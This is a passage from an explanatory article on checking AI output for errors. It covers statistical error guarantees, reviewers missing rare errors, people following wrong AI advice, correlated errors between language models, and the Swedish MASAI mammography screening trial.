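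The guaranteed 1% is a share of all invoices, including those the company hands over. If it hands over half of them, the error rate among those it keeps could be 2%. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. If nine errors get through in a sample of 1,000, there is about a 46% chance that the true rate at the chosen cut-off is above 1%. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the company could let through only four.

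The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of invoice. If crumpled scans are 5% of the total, the software could get a fifth of them wrong and still meet the target, provided it made no other errors. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that future invoices come from the same mix as the sample, so a new supplier template can invalidate the guarantee. Very low targets need large samples. For a target of 0.1%, the company needs at least 999 labelled invoices, even if no errors get through.

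### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Many companies depend on human checks without knowing how many errors those checks catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The assumed catch rate of 60% may be too high. In an experiment described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. A 30% catch rate would reduce a residual error rate of 3% to only 2.1%.

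Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed the target 7% of the time when it was in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it was in 1%.

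If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, cutting the software's error rate fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%, would cut the final error rate only about twelvefold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. A company that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the items were wrong would find that they missed 7% of the errors. If it assumed the same miss rate in daily work, where 1% of items are wrong, it would predict a final error rate of 0.07%, less than a quarter of the 0.3% that would actually occur.

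The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session, when half the cases were cancers.

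*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people probably learn to expect nothing. Invoice reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. The smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. All of this research concerns visual search, so its numbers may not apply to reading documents.

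Adding more reviewers can fail too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking a majority vote made this worse. If each of three reviewers catches an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority catches it with probability:

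> p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. When *p* is 48.9%, a majority vote of three reviewers catches 48.4% of the errors. Counting an item as suspicious if any one reviewer flags it would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

People mostly become more reluctant to report errors rather than less able to see them, so changing what they expect can help. Epping and colleagues tested this on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Among the images without feedback, 20% always showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when 50% of the images with feedback showed cancer than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

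An invoice company could also measure its catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue. About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the company has to remove them before it pays anyone.

### When reviewers follow wrong advice

A reviewer who sees the software's answer before forming an opinion may simply accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

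| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. They are not estimates of how often radiologists follow such advice in practice, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

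An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark a problem. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A company that measured its reviewers without the AI would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch when using it. The study was small and used a test set with an unusually high share of AI errors.

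More recent trials have used language models. In one, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The training did not prevent this effect, and because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect.

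People also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why, but physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A reviewer in the invoice example would make the same mistake by changing a correct amount.

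People also follow bad advice from human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's should reduce the problem, but repeating the work would remove much of the saving.

### A second model is not an independent check

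Having another model check the answers is much cheaper. If two systems each fail on 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on only one case in 10,000. But if their failures have a correlation of ρ, then for an error rate *p*:

> P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With the same correlation, two systems with 1% error rates would both be wrong on 56 cases in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

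Part of the correlation could come from faulty labels. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, three judges with independent error rates of 5% would all seem to fail on most of those items, and their errors would have an apparent correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed their results for a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each. But those models made many more errors of their own, so the true correlation between leading models may still be lower than 0.56.

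Other studies also find shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which from the vote.

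If every model gets a case wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That was only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change the figure a lot.

#### Shared errors still leave room for improvement

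In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment that Butler and Finelli cited against assuming that programs fail independently. They used AI agents instead of human programmers and ran 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

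Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. If the failures had been independent, the average for the groups would have been below one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

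A company can also defer cases to people when two models disagree. In the example with 1% error rates and a correlation of 0.56, exactly one of the models is wrong on about 0.9% of cases. If people resolve these correctly, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.56%, which is a large reduction for so little review. If the models' errors were independent, it would fall to 0.01%.

Models seem to complement one another when they look for mistakes in long documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when a company pools several systems' reports.

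A check that uses different information is more likely to be independent than one that rereads the same page. Two models may both misread a smudged invoice as $12,500, but the purchase order will still show $1,250.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best way to test whether an arrangement of people and AI works is to compare it with existing practice and count the errors that get through. The MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

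In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists' workload fell by 44%, which would mean only about one woman in nine got a second reading.

The trial estimated missed cases by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Not every interval cancer is a mistake, because some tumours only become visible after the screening, but random assignment should make such tumours about equally common in both groups. The count doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the error at the time. It also reflects how the whole screening process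 performs under real conditions, including any tendency of the radiologists to trust the AI too much and the difficulty of finding a disease that fewer than 1% of the women had.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
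| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. This is much stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference, which was the test Microsoft's translation researchers used for human parity.

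The MASAI trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" on the basis of 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

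The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening might have found many of the extra cancers anyway, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity while exposing women to needless treatment. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

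MASAI tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. It therefore supports replacing most second readings with this software but provides no evidence about removing the remaining radiologist.
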